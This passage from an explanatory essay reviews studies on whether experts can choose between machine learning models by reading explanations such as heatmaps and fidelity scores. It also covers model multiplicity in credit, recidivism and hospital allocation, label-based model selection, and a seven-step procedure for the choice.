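Experience with machine learning doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited 43 people with some experience to compare two networks meant to detect buses and trains. One network had been trained on correctly labelled photographs, and the other on a set in which everything labelled a bus or train was really a car, van or truck. Participants studied 32 photographs with both networks' predictions, then answered 15 questions, 12 of which asked which network was more likely to be right about a particular photograph.

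One group saw no heatmaps. The others saw one of three kinds, either only while studying the examples or also during the questions. Two were standard methods, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a picture. The researchers designed the third, which they call an oracle, so that the difference between the two networks' heatmaps always revealed the right answer.

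| Heatmap | Correct, heatmaps with examples only | Correct, heatmaps with examples and questions |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

The group without heatmaps was right 67.8% of the time, and no other group differed significantly from it after correcting for multiple comparisons. The SmoothGrad group scored lowest and came very close to being significantly worse than the group without heatmaps. With only about six people per group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. But a person who understood the oracle could have answered every question about individual photographs correctly, so 75.6% is a poor result. Participants interpreted the oracle in widely different ways.

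The oracle did help people describe the networks. About 42% of those who saw it noticed that one network mistook other vehicles for buses or trains, compared with 17% of those who saw no heatmaps. An expert may therefore describe a model's flaws well and still choose badly.

### Teaching people to read explanations

Some of these mistakes may come from not knowing how to read an explanation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, trained a chatbot to answer questions about explanations and tested it with 60 people who had never been involved in research on the subject. Participants had to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers, with accuracies of 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%. They saw explanations for five pictures on which all three classifiers made the same prediction, so they could tell the classifiers apart only by the explanations. They chose once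 before and once after talking to this chatbot, talking to an ordinary one or reading on their own for 15 minutes.

The table shows the share of correct choices before and after. Guessing would give a share of 0.33. SHAP divides a prediction among the features according to how much each contributed.

| Explanation | Reading alone | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.80 to 0.92 |
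| SHAP | 0.44 to 0.48 | 0.48 to 0.80 |
| LIME | 0.36 to 0.32 | 0.36 to 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.20 to 0.24 | 0.20 to 0.44 |

The new chatbot helped with every type of explanation, and the ordinary one helped less. Each figure comes from only five people, but the direction was the same in all four cases. The type of explanation mattered at least as much as the teaching. People who talked to the new chatbot about integrated gradients still did worse than people who had just seen Grad-CAM for the first time.

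Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure whether people understood explanations that contained the answer, so they chose pictures for which the more accurate classifiers had the more reasonable explanations. Their results therefore do not show that reasonable explanations are a sign of a better model. Teaching also increased people's trust, whether or not they became good at the task. With integrated gradients, average trust rose from 3.85 to 4.50 on a seven-point scale among people who still chose wrongly 56% of the time.

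### What doctors look for

Choosing between these models took little expert knowledge. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) studied people with expertise, asking 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend models that distinguish pneumonia from a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. The models were imaginary, and participants were to assume that each was 97% accurate. They judged four models, one at a time, each from a single X-ray.

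Each explanation highlighted either the region where a doctor would look or an irrelevant one, and came with a fidelity score that was either very high, such as 0.95, or very low, such as 0.05. This score is the share of slightly altered inputs for which the explanation reproduces the model's output. The researchers converted the doctors' answers to a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend) and counted only doctors who had diagnosed all four X-rays correctly.

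| Change in the explanation | Other property | Average rise in doctors' rating |
|---|---|---|
| From an irrelevant to an expected region | High fidelity | 1.81 |
| From an irrelevant to an expected region | Low fidelity | 1.11 |
| From low to high fidelity | Expected region | 0.82 |
| From low to high fidelity | Irrelevant region | 0.11 |

Only the effects of the region were statistically significant after correction for the study's 36 tests. The doctors rated models with the expected region more than a point higher even when fidelity was 0.05, a level at which the highlighted region gives almost no information about the model. One doctor wrote that the heatmap was "more important than any F value stats", meaning the fidelity score. Preferring a model that uses the right part of the lung is sensible if the explanation is faithful, but Ying and colleagues' results on unfaithful explanations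 are a reason not to rely on the highlighted region when fidelity is this low.

The effect is not limited to doctors. After the researchers taught the students to tell male monarch butterflies from females, the students judged butterfly models the same way the doctors judged X-ray models. Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople judge models by fidelity, but the evidence is weak, because neither the region nor the fidelity score had a significant effect on the students' ratings of the X-ray models.

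### Arguments for and against leaving the choice to experts

Experts can know things that no test on the available data would reveal, such as why asthmatics with pneumonia died less often than other patients. This is a good reason to involve them, but a weaker reason to let them choose models by looking at explanations, because the doctors' ratings suggest that experts partly favor what looks familiar.

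Experts who favor models whose explanations match their expectations could reject a rule that is true but surprising. In Han and colleagues' study, a faithful explanation that highlighted an unexpected region lowered a model's score by nearly two points, although the doctors believed the model was as accurate as the others. That caution is useful if the region contains a hospital tag, but it would also rule out a model that had found a real sign of disease unknown to medicine. In the sugar beet study, an expert could not have said in advance where a good classifier should look on infected leaves without visible spots. A shortcut and a discovery can look equally strange in a heatmap. Testing the model on data from another hospital or camera is a better way to tell them apart, since a shortcut is more likely to fail there.

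Experts may also disagree. In another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, people marked words that the worse of the two text classifiers should not use, and the researchers retrained it without them. After three rounds, the classifiers did much better on the web pages. Participants removed about 200 words each on average. Of the words removed, 174 were chosen by at least half of the participants, but only 68 by all of them. The researchers regard this as high agreement, but most of the words were easy to judge, unlike the choice between two plausible blood tests. People in the Proto-RSet study also differed widely in how many prototypes they removed.

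There may also be no good model to choose. In all the comparisons described above, participants had to pick one model as better. If none is good, an expert who has to choose will pick the least bad one, and others may take that choice as an endorsement.

A developer can exploit an expert's preference for certain explanations. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) cites two credit models that make the same prediction for every applicant in the data. Explanations attribute one model's predictions to gender and the other's to income and tax payments. An expert would surely prefer the second, but both would give loans to the same people. A developer who wanted to keep an unfair pattern of decisions could therefore look for a model that makes the same decisions but has explanations that sound acceptable.

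### Choosing by labels on disputed cases

If the candidates disagree about some cases, developers can find out the right answers for a few of them and keep the model that gets the most right, as DivDis does. Suppose two classifiers with two possible labels disagree on a share d of cases, and the better one is right about a share q of those. Their overall accuracies then differ by

a₁ − a₂ = d(2q − 1)

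The number of labels needed to pick the better of two classifiers depends on how often it is right when they disagree. In the LIME study, the two classifiers' accuracies on web pages differed by 11.7 percentage points. If they disagreed on 30% of the pages, the better one would be right on about 70% of the disputed pages. Someone who labelled 15 randomly chosen disputed pages and kept the classifier with more correct answers would then pick the better one about 95% of the time. If they disagreed on 70% of the pages, the better one would be right on only about 58% of the disputed pages, and the same reliability would take roughly 95 labels.

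More labeled cases make the choice of model steadily more reliable, as long as the labels are correct and the cases come from the setting where people will use the model. Showing an expert more explanations does not help if the expert misreads all of them in the same way. Choosing with labels also does not depend on whether an explanation is faithful or easy to read.

But labels cannot always replace an expert's judgement. The hospital records in the pneumonia project, for example, would have supported the dangerous rule about asthma. Labels can also take years to arrive. And if the candidates agree on every available case, labelling those cases won't help to choose between them, so someone has to alter the inputs or find unusual examples on which the candidates disagree. An expert who has studied the explanations can suggest which examples to try. Explanations are more reliable for suggesting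 what to test than for making the final choice.

### When the choice affects individuals

Suppose two equally accurate credit models disagree about one applicant, and the bank happens to use the one that refuses the loan. Black and colleagues argue that the bank cannot justify the refusal by its model's accuracy, since the other is just as accurate. They call the choice of model arbitrary if nobody thought about it. A random choice is not arbitrary in their view, because someone decided to leave it to chance and can give reasons for doing so.

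One proposal is that developers set, justify and document their criteria for an acceptable model, and consider only models that meet them. A lender might require a model to be more than 95% accurate, use only recent banking activity, and have nearly equal true positive rates across demographic groups. The lender should also record its limits on money, staff and data, so that others can judge whether it searched hard enough for a better model.

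If several models meet the criteria, Black and colleagues suggest three ways to proceed:

- The models can vote on each case. This suits a government agency, which has a special duty to be consistent.
- The decision-maker can draw a model at random for each decision. This suits frequent, low-stakes decisions such as which advertisement to show.
- Each organisation can draw one model at random and use it for everyone. This suits lenders and employers, because someone whom one of them rejects may succeed with another.

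According to Black and colleagues, Creel and Hellman hold that arbitrariness matters only when many organisations use the same algorithm and exclude the same people everywhere. Black and colleagues reply that American credit laws seem designed to prevent arbitrary decisions even when there are other lenders. This disagreement matters less for public authorities such as prison services, because prisoners cannot choose a different one.

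Prisons in Catalonia have used a scoring system since 2009 to help assess the risk that someone will return to prison after release. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 simple scoring systems with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups. The systems gave the features very different weights, so their explanations would have differed considerably. Yet two systems chosen at random made the same prediction about a person 91% of the time on average, and all 78 agreed for nearly 70% of people.

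For the remaining 30%, Singh and Castillo recommend using the lowest score from any of the systems. They reject voting because it makes the result harder to interpret, and random choice because the people involved tend to dislike it. Their rule follows the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Prisoners rarely know that an equally good system would have given them a lower score, so under this rule they get the score a successful appeal would have won, without having to appeal.

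Among people released in 2019, the rule wrongly classed 27.8% of those who did not return to prison as likely to return, compared with 43.0% for single scoring systems that had not been chosen for equal error rates. But it missed 31.1% of those who did return, compared with 17.0%. For the 1,881 people in the test, this is about 200 fewer false alarms and nearly 80 more missed cases. Part of the difference may come from how the systems were chosen rather than from the rule. Someone also has to decide how large the pool of systems should be, because adding a system can lower a person's score but never raise it.

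*Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a hospital that has too few places in a care programme to enrol every patient who might qualify. The hospital chooses among 1,000 patients, using near-optimal models to predict who will have chronic illnesses. The researchers generated these models in four ways, such as using different features or resampling the training data. Depending on the method, 10% to 30% of the patients who qualified were not selected by any of the models, so the hospital's choice of model made no difference to them.

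Jain and colleagues compare the models' choices with every selection that would have included the same number of qualified patients. Many of those selections would have been fairer, but no one can identify them until it is clear who qualified. A hospital could use a partial lottery instead. With 100 places, for example, it would give 75 to the patients with the highest predictions and draw the other 25 at random from the next 50. In four simulated settings, this lowered the share of selected patients who qualified by at most about two percentage points.

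Experts should judge whether each candidate model's reasons make sense. A doctor, for example, is the right person to say whether a high creatinine level should raise the predicted risk of death. But medical training does not settle how many missed cases are acceptable in return for fewer false alarms, because that depends on how much weight to give different people's interests. The organisation that answers for the decisions should settle such questions openly, preferably after consulting the people affected.

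### A procedure for the choice

1. **State expectations before anyone sees the candidates.** Experts write down which features should matter, in which direction, and which should not matter at all. They also say how sure they are, so that a surprising rule leads to a test instead of an automatic veto. The responsible organisation sets the minimum accuracy and the acceptable balance of errors. Developers can build firm expectations into training, as Singh and Castillo did by ensuring that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's score.

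2. **Prepare the explanations.** Developers check fidelity first and withhold explanations that fail, since experts may ignore a low fidelity score. They teach the experts to read the rest. They can also slip in a model with a known fault. If the experts do not notice the fault, their approval of the other candidates means little.

3. **Review disputed cases.** Developers collect cases from the intended setting on which the candidates disagree, along with a random sample of other cases in case all the candidates share an error. At least two experts label them independently, without seeing the predictions or explanations. If the experts often disagree with each other, the labels cannot support a confident choice.

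4. **Test reliance.** For every feature that worries an expert, developers change it and see whether the predictions follow, including in cases where it points to the wrong answer. They test surprising but plausible rules on data from another source.

5. **Allow the experts to reject every candidate.** The organisation decides in advance what happens then, such as collecting more data, training different models or continuing without one. Otherwise the pressure to use something will favour the least bad model.

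6. **Settle what remains by a rule chosen beforehand.** If several candidates pass, the organisation can use a vote, a random draw or the result most favourable to the person concerned.

7. **Record the reasons.** The record lists the criteria, the candidates, the test results, any disagreements between experts and the limits of the search. Someone who receives an unfavourable decision can then find out why the organisation used this model, and an auditor can check whether the reasons still hold when the data change.
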